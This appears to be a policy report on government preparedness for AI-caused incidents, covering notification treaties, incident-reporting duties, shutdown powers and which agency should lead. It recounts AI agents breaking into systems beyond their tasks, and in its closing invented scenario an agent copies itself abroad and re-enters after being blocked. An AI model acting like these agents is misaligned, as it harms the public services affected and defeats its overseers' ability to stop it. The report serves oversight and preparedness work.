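States accepted a much firmer duty for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radioactivity two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties.

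| | 1986 convention | American-Chinese channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding treaty with more than 100 parties | Political agreement between two governments |
| When to warn | When a release of radioactive material could cross a border and matter for safety in another state | Not publicly specified |
| Whom to warn | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The other government |
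| What to say | Time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and development, and any protective measures | Not publicly specified |
| Contact points | Named by each country and available at all times | Not publicly named |

The convention covers accidents at company facilities as well as government ones. A similar treaty for AI could have required the United States to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, whatever OpenAI chose to do. But the government could only have passed on what it knew. The operator of a damaged reactor usually finds out quickly, whereas OpenAI took weeks to find its agent's break-in. Outsiders are also less likely to trace an AI incident to its source. Swedish scientists could tell from the radioactive particles that a reactor had failed, and from the wind roughly where it was, but a break-in by an AI agent may look like any other hacker's work. A treaty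 on AI incidents would therefore depend on domestic rules that make companies monitor their agents and report what they find.

The convention also shows that states can agree on a duty to warn without agreeing on everything else. They left each government to judge when a release matters for safety, set no penalty for failing to notify, and made notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exception for military systems. It would also have to address the risk that a detailed warning about how an agent broke in could help somebody repeat the attack, a problem that is less acute for reactors.

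### Proposals for warning other countries

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Governments would agree on triggers and a basic severity scale, name a global coordinator, and exchange reports in compatible formats. Each country would have a contact point available at all hours, as police forces already do under cybercrime treaties. Officials would also prepare to send authenticated messages by radio and other analogue means, in case an incident disrupted the internet or filled it with false warnings.

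Truby's definition of an AI emergency includes events in which governments only suspect that AI is involved. This is sensible because the first signs usually look like an ordinary outage. However, he limits the term to events that risk severe cross-border harm and are more than any one country can handle, which would exclude every control incident of 2026 described so far.

Truby chooses the United Nations as coordinator because an AI emergency would cross alliances and because countries without advanced AI would need help too. The main objection is political, because a UN coordinator would depend on information from the United States and China, which have chosen to deal with each other directly. A network of national contact points, which Australia could have used in September, would be easier to achieve because countries could join one at a time without a global coordinator.

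A more modest proposal is a common format for describing what happened. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review on the British institute's July tests suggests a short record that companies and governments could share across borders. It would state:

- the agent's original task and the tools it had
- what it did or tried to do beyond that task, and the evidence for this
- how somebody detected and contained it
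- any effects on outsiders
- the conditions under which testing or use resumed.

The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about what the agent intended, and the agent's own explanation would not replace logs. It would also cover near-misses, which Truby's system would leave out. Countries could use the record without having identical AI laws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has already done some of the groundwork by agreeing on definitions that distinguish AI incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it.

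The article acknowledges that protected logs and careful investigations require staff and equipment that small developers may not have, so a demanding standard could leave only the largest companies able to report. It suggests reducing this burden with templates, shared testing facilities and narrow disclosure rules. This seems reasonable for near-misses, where a report can wait for an investigation. In an emergency, a foreign government would need only a few of these facts on the first day, mainly what the agent could reach and whether anyone had stopped it.

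## Proposals for planning offices, reporting duties and emergency powers

Before the incidents of 2026, researchers had described many of the weaknesses those incidents exposed. From 2021 onwards, think tanks, academics and a parliamentary committee proposed offices to write the missing plans, laws requiring developers to report incidents, and powers to shut down a dangerous AI system. Governments have adopted some of the ideas on planning and reporting, mostly in voluntary form. They have been more cautious about shutdown powers, which could do great damage if used by mistake or for the wrong reasons.

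### A planning office in Washington

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness office to address three possible failures. The government might never receive a warning. An official might receive one but not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not understand why a model that is very good at AI research would be a security problem. Or the right people might be warned in time but have no plan to follow.

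The office, based on the White House's pandemic office, would forecast which dangerous abilities AI models were likely to gain and stay in regular contact with developers. It would write contingency plans, coordinate the other agencies and alert the president in an emergency. Each plan would cover a specific scenario and state what would trigger it, with a flowchart of the main decisions and contact details for the right people at AI companies, cloud providers and security agencies. One precedent is the Department of Transportation's guidebook for chemical spills, which firefighters can use within minutes of reaching a crash.

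Agencies would agree in writing on who does what and rehearse it in regular drills. To hear of problems early, officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. They would also place auditors inside the companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power stations. Employees who saw something alarming could call a hotline whose staff were trained to recognise an AI emergency.

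Such an office could not make a company do anything, but a planner does not need to hold powers if the plan says who does. In one of the scenarios, runaway AI progress, the government halts the model's development within 48 hours. Wasil and colleagues do not name the law that would allow this, and they expect the president and senior advisers to make the later decisions. If staff had to write an official's name and a statute beside each step, they would soon find the steps that had neither. Neglect is a bigger danger than a lack of powers, as the emptying of the pandemic office in 2025 showed.

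The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would rely more on existing institutions. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends a permanent working group on AI and national security, which the White House science office and the National Security Council would run together. It would resemble the Cyber Response Group, the White House committee that meets both during and between cyberattacks.

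The working group would write what CNAS calls policy playbooks. For each risk, a playbook would list the powers the government already has and explain how a warning reaches the people who can use those powers. The group would write the playbooks in advance because ordinary policymaking is slow. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a new federal regulation typically takes two to three years. The Trump administration produced its AI Action Plan of July 2025 in only 180 days, but in that time the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled.

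CNAS also wants CISA to update its incident response playbooks, which tell federal agencies how to handle a cyberattack. The version in use in 2025 covered confirmed or suspected malicious activity, so it did not fit an AI agent that breaks into a system without an attacker directing it. The new version would add AI system failures that endanger infrastructure or national security.

It also proposes more exercises, building on two that CISA held in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, the FBI and the NSA took part in the June exercise, and Australia sent observers. Two years later, when OpenAI had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, it still wrote to a public inbox. After an exercise, someone evidently also needs to put the right contact details into a plan.

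An AI Security Review Board would investigate incidents and publish its findings. Its predecessor for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated how Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023 and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. But its members worked part-time and could not compel companies to give evidence. They had completed only three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. The proposed board would have full-time members and the power to demand documents, a power METR lacked when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

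The United States has since adopted parts of this programme. The Super Intelligence Force resembles the working group, although the Director of National Intelligence chairs it, and the key practices of October 2026 define a control incident more precisely than CNAS did. But the Force's published tasks do not include a review board. CNAS also wanted Congress to give the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, about 100 staff and $59.2 million a year, nearly six times its allocation in November 2026.

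The CNAS programme would also leave it unclear who leads. It would make the testing centre the lead agency for AI risks, but the White House working group would coordinate policy and CISA would run the exercises. If an AI agent disrupted hospitals and ports on the same day, all three could reasonably expect to be in charge.

### A chief risk officer in London

In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, called for the British government to appoint a chief risk officer, a senior official who would check everyone else's planning. That December, a House of Lords committee on risk planning recommended the same post, at the head of a new office for preparedness and resilience.

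CLTR based its proposal for a government chief risk officer on the "three lines of defence" that banks use. Departments would manage their own risks day to day, the chief risk officer's unit would set standards and challenge the departments' plans, and independent auditors would check the whole system. The government did not create the post and instead announced a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office in December 2022, a weaker role that mainly involves guidance and good practice.

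No British department publicly owns the risk of a large-scale AI-caused incident. A chief risk officer responsible for inspecting each department's plan would have noticed that there was no plan for such an incident, and could have pressed the Prime Minister to make a department write one.

However, the officer could not have forced a department to accept the task, and might have added to the confusion over responsibility, because Britain already has lead departments and a Cabinet Office that leads "alongside" them. The officer would add little confusion by only checking plans and staying out of the response. It is harder to get departments to act on the officer's criticism. A cabinet minister for resilience, which the Lords' National Resilience Committee requested in November 2026, would have more influence over them.

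### Warning the government about dangerous abilities

Some proposals would make developers warn the government before anything goes wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo published during Joe Biden's presidency, gives an example of how this would work. A developer discovers that its new model can find and exploit software flaws without human help. It reports this to a clearinghouse in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The clearinghouse passes the report to CISA, which checks the claim, then arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find and repair their own flaws.

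Reporting would be mandatory only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the requirement would affect a handful of companies. The memo puts the clearinghouse's initial cost at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

The Federation of American Scientists also comes closer than most to assigning leads. Under its proposal, a different agency would head a working group for each kind of risk, such as the Energy Department for nuclear weapons and CISA for cyberattacks. Loss of control would have its own group. If a dangerous ability fitted none of the categories, the government's AI testing centre would lead until officials found a more suitable lead. A similar default in Australia would have made somebody responsible for examining OpenAI's agent.

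In very severe cases, such as a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives, the lead would pass to the president and the National Security Council. That trigger would work for a model that can design a pathogen, because specialists can estimate how many people the pathogen might kill. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that has escaped its limits but has not yet hurt anybody.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI already required some reports, but the Federation warned that the next administration might overturn it and asked Congress to pass a law. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and most federal reporting on AI is now voluntary. His June 2026 order revived two of the ideas, a clearinghouse and a review of new models, but only for software flaws and cyberattacks.

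A warning about what a model can do would not have revealed the incidents of 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face and may well have known that they could break into computers, but it did not know for a week that they had done so. The Federation accepts that governments also need incident reports, but considers early warnings more valuable because they can prevent the worst incidents.

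### Reporting incidents within a day

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting duty with much more detail on what counts as an incident. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. His scheme has four steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help an amateur attack the power grid, and support this with test results.
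2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident. The developer must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. The agency coordinates emergency containment if the incident needs it.
4. Afterwards, the agency can demand records and access to the model to find the cause. It can then order every relevant developer, including those not involved, to improve its safeguards.

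In his worked example, a developer finds that somebody has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. This weakens the developer's claim that nobody could get round the model's safeguards. The developer phones the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid operator and tells the police what it knows about the attacker. The investigation of the cause begins 20 days after the first report.

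Ortega derives these rules from nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. American laboratories must report within 24 hours when certain engineered organisms escape containment, even if nobody falls ill. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a backup barrier against radiation had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. A similar rule for AI would produce reports of near-misses, which tend to rank low on scales based on harm.

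Ortega's examples of government containment are less convincing as a model for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration could close American airspace about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center in 2001 because it already controlled the airspace and could speak to every pilot through its own controllers. An AI agency would be in a much weaker position unless the law also let it give orders to developers and cloud providers. Ortega does not say which agency should be responsible for containment.

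The scheme would not have covered the Medicare breach, because it applies to publicly released models and OpenAI's agent was an internal experiment. Ortega notes that the scheme could in principle extend to internal use. With that change, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 13 August 2026, the day after its security team is known to have recorded it and four weeks before the company told Australia. But because the proposal is for domestic law, the report would have gone to an American agency, and Australia would still have depended on the US government to pass the warning on.

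Companies could also game the definition by making as few claims as possible, since an event can only weaken a claim the company has made. Ortega tentatively suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on a few broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, and how hard a company must look for incidents.

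### Whether false alarms would overwhelm the agency

A duty this broad could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Ortega thinks his definition would reduce the problem because developers would write down their claims in advance. Staff would then compare an event with that list instead of guessing whether it "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, which is the test in the OECD's definition of a hazard. That seems right for narrow claims about specific attacks. It is less clear for the broad claims he would add to stop companies gaming the system, because one user successfully tricking a model might slightly weaken a claim that the model is safe, and so require a report.

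Judging by figures from 2026, the workload would probably be manageable. Mitiga's co-founder estimated that four large developers had more than 80 incidents between July and October, or about 20 a month. Even if including near-misses raised that figure tenfold, an office with a few dozen staff could probably sort through the reports. A false alarm takes a lot of resources only when a report automatically triggers an emergency response. If a company's call only requires an official to review the evidence that day, most false alarms would take a few hours' work.

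Governments have since brought weaker duties into force. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control is in itself reportable under the law only if it causes death or injury. The European code's shortest deadline is two days. Only California's 24-hour deadline is as short as the one Ortega proposes, and his would apply to many more events.

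### Who would order a shutdown

Reports and plans are of limited use if nobody can stop the system. For loss-of-control incidents, Somani and colleagues recommend a division of work that leaves the most urgent decisions to companies. Governments would agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, track the large computing resources that AI needs, and consider making reports compulsory. Developers would write procedures for escalating warnings and prepare measures to contain a model.

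This makes practical sense because the developer's engineers can act fastest. But shutting down a leading model could cost a company a lot of money, and its managers might wait for more evidence. A government would then need the power to overrule them. Delay is dangerous because, according to Somani and colleagues, containment may not work once an AI system controls significant resources.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between two kinds of shutdown decision. If a loss of control is accidental, for instance because thousands of trading agents are reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically under rules that officials set in advance. American stock exchanges work this way. If a main share index falls 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and nobody has to take that decision in the middle of a crash. If an AI system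 is actively resisting control, he recommends a series of increasingly drastic measures, each of which somebody must authorise. His scale has three classes:

| Class | If the loss of control is accidental | If the AI system resists control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic off switches, and points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators within one country | Shutdown of networks and computing centres, coordinated with other countries |
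| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

He thinks circuit-breakers would be fairly easy politically, because governments can install them now and reset them quickly. The drastic measures would need national-security-level authorisation. In the United States that presumably means the president, but he names neither an office nor a law in his summary.

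The distinction would be hard to apply in the first hours. An agent that keeps reconnecting after engineers cut it off might be resisting them, or it might be following a badly written instruction to restore its connection whenever it fails. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two types can overlap, so a plan should probably specify who decides which type applies and what responders may do while that person is still unsure.

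### What American emergency law allows

The United States has many emergency powers, but few that would let an official order a private company to switch off its own AI system. CNAS reviewed the main ones:

| Law or power | Who uses it | What it allows | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president | Access to more than 130 powers in other laws | It contains no powers of its own |
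| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, after declaring an emergency | Blocking or regulating dealings with foreigners | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Directing industry and demanding information for national defence | Congress has to renew it and let it lapse in September 2025 |
| CISA emergency directives | CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Ordering civilian agencies to act within hours or days | They do not bind private companies, except those running government systems |

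CISA's directives show that a narrow power can work well. In 2024 CISA gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a widely used remote-access product after its maker disclosed a critical flaw. If a faulty AI agent were running in several of these agencies, CISA could probably order its removal in the same way, but it could not give that order to a private hospital chain or to the agent's developer.

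The Defense Production Act could help the government gather information. Biden used it to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Critics objected that he was using a law meant for military supply to regulate an industry in peacetime. The objection would be weaker during an emergency, but a president who had to defend a new reading of the law in court might lose days.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. A control incident probably would not meet that condition, and closing communications networks would be far too blunt a response to most incidents.

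In 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed emergency powers over critical computer networks, and opponents attacked the bill as an "internet kill switch". Egypt's government cut off the internet during mass protests in January 2011, which invited comparison with the bill. The senators added a clause that forbade the president from shutting down the internet, but Congress never passed the bill. Any proposal for an AI shutdown power is likely to meet the same suspicion.

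### The British debate and the danger of abuse

In Britain, the think tank CLTR argued in 2025 that ministers needed new emergency powers to restrict public access to a dangerous AI model and to make AI companies share information. Gruetzemacher's review of the field lists a 2026 study by CLTR researchers on gaps in the government's arrangements for loss of control over AI.

The House of Lords proposal for a last-resort shutdown power, which the government rejected in September 2026, would have gone further. The government replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". This is a good argument against a general switch, because hospitals, banks and ministries now depend on AI products, and turning them all off would probably cause a larger emergency than it solved. But developers already stop single agents and suspend single models when something goes wrong, so the reply is a poor argument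 against a power to do the same.

Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act instead, but no government has made emergency regulations under it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers used public health law and a new act of Parliament. Officials who wanted to shut down a model would therefore be using an untried power that was not drafted with AI in mind.

The main argument against any new power is that governments may abuse it or keep it after the danger has passed. The American record gives some reason for concern. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, presidents declared 71 national emergencies between 1976 and 2025 and based 65 of them mainly on the law about foreign transactions. The first, declared over Iran in 1979, has stayed in force for decades. A power over AI could be more tempting to abuse, because millions of people use these systems to find information. A minister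 could, for example, suspend a chatbot just before an election and claim that it was spreading dangerous instructions.

CNAS accepts that acting quickly must not weaken democratic accountability. It wants the White House working group to report to Congress every quarter on the risks, what agencies are doing about them and any powers those agencies lack. These reports would help Congress write better laws, but they would come too late to stop a wrongful shutdown.

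A law could build stricter limits into the power itself. It might let one named minister order one company to suspend one model for 72 hours, and require a judge's approval for anything longer and a public explanation afterwards. Such a power would be of little use for a large political crackdown but would have been enough for the incidents of 2026. It would not be enough against a model whose copies were running on servers abroad, or for the shutdown of networks and power that Gruetzemacher has in mind. Those decisions affect so many people that a government would need wider emergency powers and much stronger grounds for using them.

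### Making a shutdown bearable

Officials with ample legal power to order a shutdown might still hesitate if people would die as a result. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society for a shutdown, giving priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power. Ministers are more likely to disconnect a cloud provider in time if they know that hospitals can manage without it for two weeks.

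He also argues that these preparations would discourage an AI system from attempting a takeover by making success less certain. This is speculative, because it assumes the system plans strategically and takes such preparations into account. The argument about ministers is much stronger, because responders to ordinary cyberattacks already face the same choice whenever disconnecting a network would interrupt patient care.

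Gruetzemacher considers this approach easier politically than slowing AI development, and it can start immediately. But stockpiles and spare generators are expensive, and governments tend to cut spending on them when nothing has gone wrong for a few years. Much of the equipment would also help in a storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack, so a finance ministry could approve the spending without believing that loss of control is likely.

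### Finding enough specialists

A lead body also needs people who understand the system that has gone wrong. The US government employs too few of them and would need months to hire more, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and co-authors, published by the Institute for Law & AI. Even the quicker hiring routes routinely take three to six months, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A Secret clearance usually takes several more months, and the highest clearances can take six months to over a year.

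The report describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In one, an AI agent escapes its limits and spreads across networks. In another, somebody remotely activates a hidden flaw in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure. In a third, a defence system's misclassification sets off a military escalation. Responding to these crises would require different specialists, most of whom work for AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups.

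Each quick way to bring specialists into government has a drawback. Under one law, agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost, but they cannot borrow from for-profit companies. They can hire company employees as consultants, but consultants are not allowed to do the work of regular staff. A more flexible type of appointment has no cost-sharing arrangement, so a specialist might have to accept a large pay cut.

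The main remedy is a national AI reserve corps. Its members would keep their normal jobs, get security clearances in advance, train together, and join the government for short periods in a crisis. They would have job protection like that of military reservists. The report suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. Smaller steps include listing the experts agencies already employ and keeping contractors on retainer.

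The corps would have a serious problem with conflicts of interest. If OpenAI's agents caused an incident, OpenAI's employees would understand them best, but many of those employees probably own shares in the company. Employees of a rival would have the opposite interest. The report recognises that the ethics rules are vital, but also that few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. Companies might also refuse to release their best engineers during a crisis, when the companies need them most. Reservists from universities and national laboratories would avoid some of these problems, though they may know less about the newest models.

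The alternative is a permanent team, which Britain has in its AI Security Institute. According to the surge report, a team of several hundred specialists would be too expensive for the US government, which cannot match private salaries. A country probably needs both, because reservists can add numbers but someone already in government has to know whom to call up. Slow clearances delay permanent staff too, as happened to CISA's recruits in 2026.

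### Planning for events that nobody can specify

A more basic doubt about all these proposals is that nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control over AI, whereas emergency managers can describe a severe flood in detail because they have seen many. Specialists do not even agree on what "loss of control" covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* how quickly the term has spread into policy. Apollo Research, where they work, complains that officials have to act on it without a shared understanding of what it means. A sceptic could conclude that detailed plans would be guesswork and might give governments false confidence.

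Wasil and colleagues reply that a scenario only needs to be plausible. Governments plan for terrorist attacks without knowing the target or the date. Their scenarios rest on several disputed assumptions, such as that AI could soon speed up AI research, but they argue that the government should prepare even if only some of these hold. This is a good reason to prepare in general, but a weaker reason to write a detailed plan for any one scenario, because the real incident will probably be different.

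Other proposals call for resources that could be used in many kinds of crisis. The surge report recommends a reserve of varied specialists for this reason, and presents its seven scenarios as illustrations. The London think tank Chatham House recommends ready-made crisis arrangements that international organisations could activate without negotiating a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

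The incidents of 2026 support this approach. Few planners would have imagined a model that submits 20 visa applications because a practice form failed to load, but they could have predicted that somebody would have to receive Anthropic's report, question the company, judge whether the behaviour might continue and inform the public. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises similar questions about an international emergency, such as who declares one and who speaks to the public when false messages are spreading. A government can answer these questions without knowing what the AI system will do. The dedicated plan that Grundy and Sadler proposed for Australia would have settled several of them.

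Uncertainty is a much greater problem for emergency powers than for planning offices. An office can prepare for a vaguely defined danger at little risk to anyone, but a vague law would let ministers shut down almost any AI system and leave a court with no clear way to review the decision. The law would need a trigger based on facts officials could check during the incident. For example, it could require that an agent is still acting outside its limits and could cause serious harm, and that its operator has failed to stop it within a fixed number of hours.

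## Five candidates for the lead, tried on one incident

A government choosing who should lead its response to AI-caused incidents has five main candidates: the regulator of the affected sector, the national cyber agency, a dedicated AI body, a security or intelligence chief, and the centre of government (the office that works directly for the head of government). None of them appears to have led the response to a large-scale AI-caused incident, so the closest examples come from other emergencies and from regulation.

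| Candidate | Best argument | Best objection | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | It can start at once and give orders to the banks or hospitals it supervises | Its authority ends at the edge of its sector | Britain's health department early in the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Cyber agency | Its staff already trace intrusions at any hour | AI systems can do harm without breaking into anything | Australia's National Office of Cyber Security, which coordinates cyber incidents |
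| AI body | Its staff can judge whether a developer's explanation is true | It has no authority over banks or hospitals and little experience of emergencies | The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models |
| Security or intelligence chief | The chief sees secret intelligence and can reach the head of government quickly | The job involves working in secret and looking for enemies | Jay Clayton, who chairs the American Super Intelligence Force |
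| Centre of government | It can settle disputes between ministries | It has few specialists and often hears late | Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates until somebody confirms a lead |

### The candidates under six tests

The ratings below are judgements of how well each candidate would usually perform in a country with arrangements like Australia's or Britain's. Speed means how soon a body could start work, and independence means independence from the AI industry.

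| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Legal power over the developer | Power over affected sectors | Speed | Public accountability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Weak | Weak | Strong in one sector | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cyber agency | Medium | Weak | Weak | Strong | Medium | Medium |
| AI body | Strong | Weak | Weak | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Security or intelligence chief | Medium | Weak | Weak | Medium | Weak | Medium |
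| Centre of government | Weak | Weak | Medium | Medium | Strong | Medium |

All five candidates have little legal power over the developer. To fix that, a country needs a law, or an agreement with the country where the developer is based, whichever lead it chooses.

The sector regulator can act before anyone knows the cause. A financial regulator knows which payments matter most and can order a bank to stop using a faulty product. It also has little stake in the success of AI companies. But it is poorly placed to lead once an incident spreads to other sectors. The Covid-19 inquiry objected to Britain's health department leading for the same reason. That department understood diseases, whereas a financial regulator would probably understand neither the AI agent nor the other sectors the agent had disrupted.

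A cyber agency has people on duty at night who can read a computer's logs and talk to a developer's engineers. But it can usually only advise private companies, unless it also regulates AI services, as China's does. To lead, the agency also needs somebody to call it, which took nine days in Australia.

The case for an AI body rests on its knowledge. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* recommends the American testing centre as the lead agency for AI risks partly because a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise. For the same reason, such a body is the least independent candidate, since its staff need access that companies often grant voluntarily, and many will have worked for those companies or hope to. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, suggests a narrower role that seems to suit an AI body better. It would receive sensitive reports about what models can do and pass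 them to an agency equipped to act on them, such as the Department of Homeland Security.

Whether a security or intelligence chief would lead well depends heavily on the person. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but was a Wall Street lawyer for many years and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He would therefore be unusually well prepared for an incident that hit banks. His Force depends on others for technical advice. At its first meeting, it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers, and Stan lists "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects.

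Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's remit covers financial and emergency services. Its task there is to examine risks and make recommendations, and it can't give orders to a bank or an ambulance service. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her objection would matter more if Clayton led a response, because people affected by his decisions would want to know what law he was acting under.

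MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton on developers whose products hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." But the Force also exists to keep America ahead in AI, and Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". The two aims would conflict if the safest course were to take a leading American model offline for a month.

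The centre of government has the most authority over other ministries. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to monitor how well other departments had prepared for whole-system emergencies, help them correct problems, and take unresolved problems to a committee of cabinet ministers. The centre also answers to voters more directly than the other candidates for the lead do. But its staff are generalists, and a prime minister who has promised voters an AI boom may not judge an AI company impartially. If the centre led on every small incident, its staff would have little time for anything else.

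### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A software supplier maintains computer systems for banks and ambulance services, using an AI agent that it rents from a foreign developer. At hour 0, payments fail at 40 banks and ambulance dispatch stops in two cities. These look like two ordinary outages. At hour 10, engineers notice that the failed systems have the same supplier and suspect a common source. At hour 30, the developer confirms that its agent changed settings in all of them without being told to.

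The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent runs on the developer's servers abroad, and only the developer can switch it off.
- The supplier can shut the agent out of its network, but only for all its customers at once. Ambulance dispatch would then recover within an hour. The banks would lose software that they need for that night's settlement, in which they pay one another what they owe.
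- The supplier will shut the agent out if the financial regulator and the health ministry both tell it to, but not if they disagree.
- The financial regulator can give orders to banks, and the health ministry can give orders to ambulance services.
- The cyber agency, the AI body and the intelligence chief can investigate and advise but cannot give orders to companies. The centre has no legal powers of its own, but ministers and regulators accept its decisions when they disagree.
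- Nobody in the country can give orders to the developer. It cooperates, but it needs until hour 30 to search its records, whoever asks.
- The financial regulator and the health ministry lead in their own sectors until the known facts bring the incident within another candidate's remit. A suspected common source is enough for the cyber agency, the intelligence chief or the centre. The AI body's remit begins only when somebody knows that AI is the cause.
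- A country that has chosen the AI body still uses its cyber agency for suspected intrusions.
- There is no contingency plan. Each handover takes two hours, while the new lead learns the facts.

| Candidate chosen as lead | Who leads at hour 0 | Hour 10 | Hour 30 | Handovers | Missing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Financial regulator and health ministry, separately | The same two | The same two | 0 | Deciding for both sectors; orders to the developer |
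| Cyber agency | The same two | Cyber agency | Cyber agency | 1 | Orders to either sector or to the developer |
| AI body | The same two | Cyber agency | AI body | 2 | Orders to either sector or to the developer |
| Intelligence chief | The same two | Intelligence chief | Intelligence chief | 1 | Orders to either sector or to the developer |
| Centre of government | The same two | Centre | Centre | 1 | Orders to the developer |

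For the first ten hours, the choice of lead makes no difference. Two sector authorities deal with what they think are two unrelated outages, and neither has a reason to call the other. More experts at the centre or in an AI body would not help unless somebody told them about both outages.

The hardest decision comes at hour 10. The health ministry wants the supplier to shut the agent out immediately, while the financial regulator wants to wait until after settlement. If the two authorities remain separate leads, they have to negotiate as equals while people in two cities wait longer for ambulances. The cyber agency could explain the technical options to both but could not choose between them. The centre can settle the dispute in one meeting, which is the main reason to rank it first here. It should still include the cyber agency in that meeting, because ministers would need to know how likely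 the agent is to do further damage overnight.

By hour 30, responders have to decide whether it is safe to let the agent back in. An AI body would be best at judging this, but if it took the lead then, it would be taking over the whole response to answer one question. A country would get the same benefit by having the AI body advise whoever already leads. No candidate could stop the developer from restarting the agent for customers elsewhere.

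The cyber agency comes second because choosing it would at least put one organisation in charge of finding the source. The sector authorities come third. An intelligence chief comes fourth because his staff would probably spend the 20 hours after the handover looking for a foreign attacker who did not exist. The AI body comes last because it would take the lead so late.

This incident favours the centre because two sectors have to make one decision. If the agent had disrupted only the 40 banks, the financial regulator would rank first, because it could have made the decision itself at hour 10 without any handover.

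### The same incident as a crime and as a loss of control

Suppose instead that a criminal group stole the supplier's login and told the agent to disrupt the banks and ambulance services. A ransom demand arrives at hour 10, and the supplier can lock the criminals out by cancelling the login, without shutting the agent out for everyone. The other assumptions stay the same.

The cyber agency now ranks first. Everyone can see that this is an attack, the agency's staff know how to check 40 banks for anything the intruders left behind, and the two sectors no longer have to agree on a painful decision. The police would investigate alongside it. In the United States, prosecutors in both cities might open cases against the same group. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force could prevent a clash because it can ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an investigation and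 before they bring charges, according to National Law Review. The intelligence chief moves up to third because there is now somebody to look for, probably abroad. The most important missing power is now power over that group, which may be living in a country that will not arrest it. Power over the developer matters less because the developer has every reason to help.

In the other variant, nobody misused the agent, but at hour 30 its developer reports being unable to stop it. The agent has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, including some at a domestic cloud provider that also serves hospitals. Each time engineers block one copy, another gets back in.

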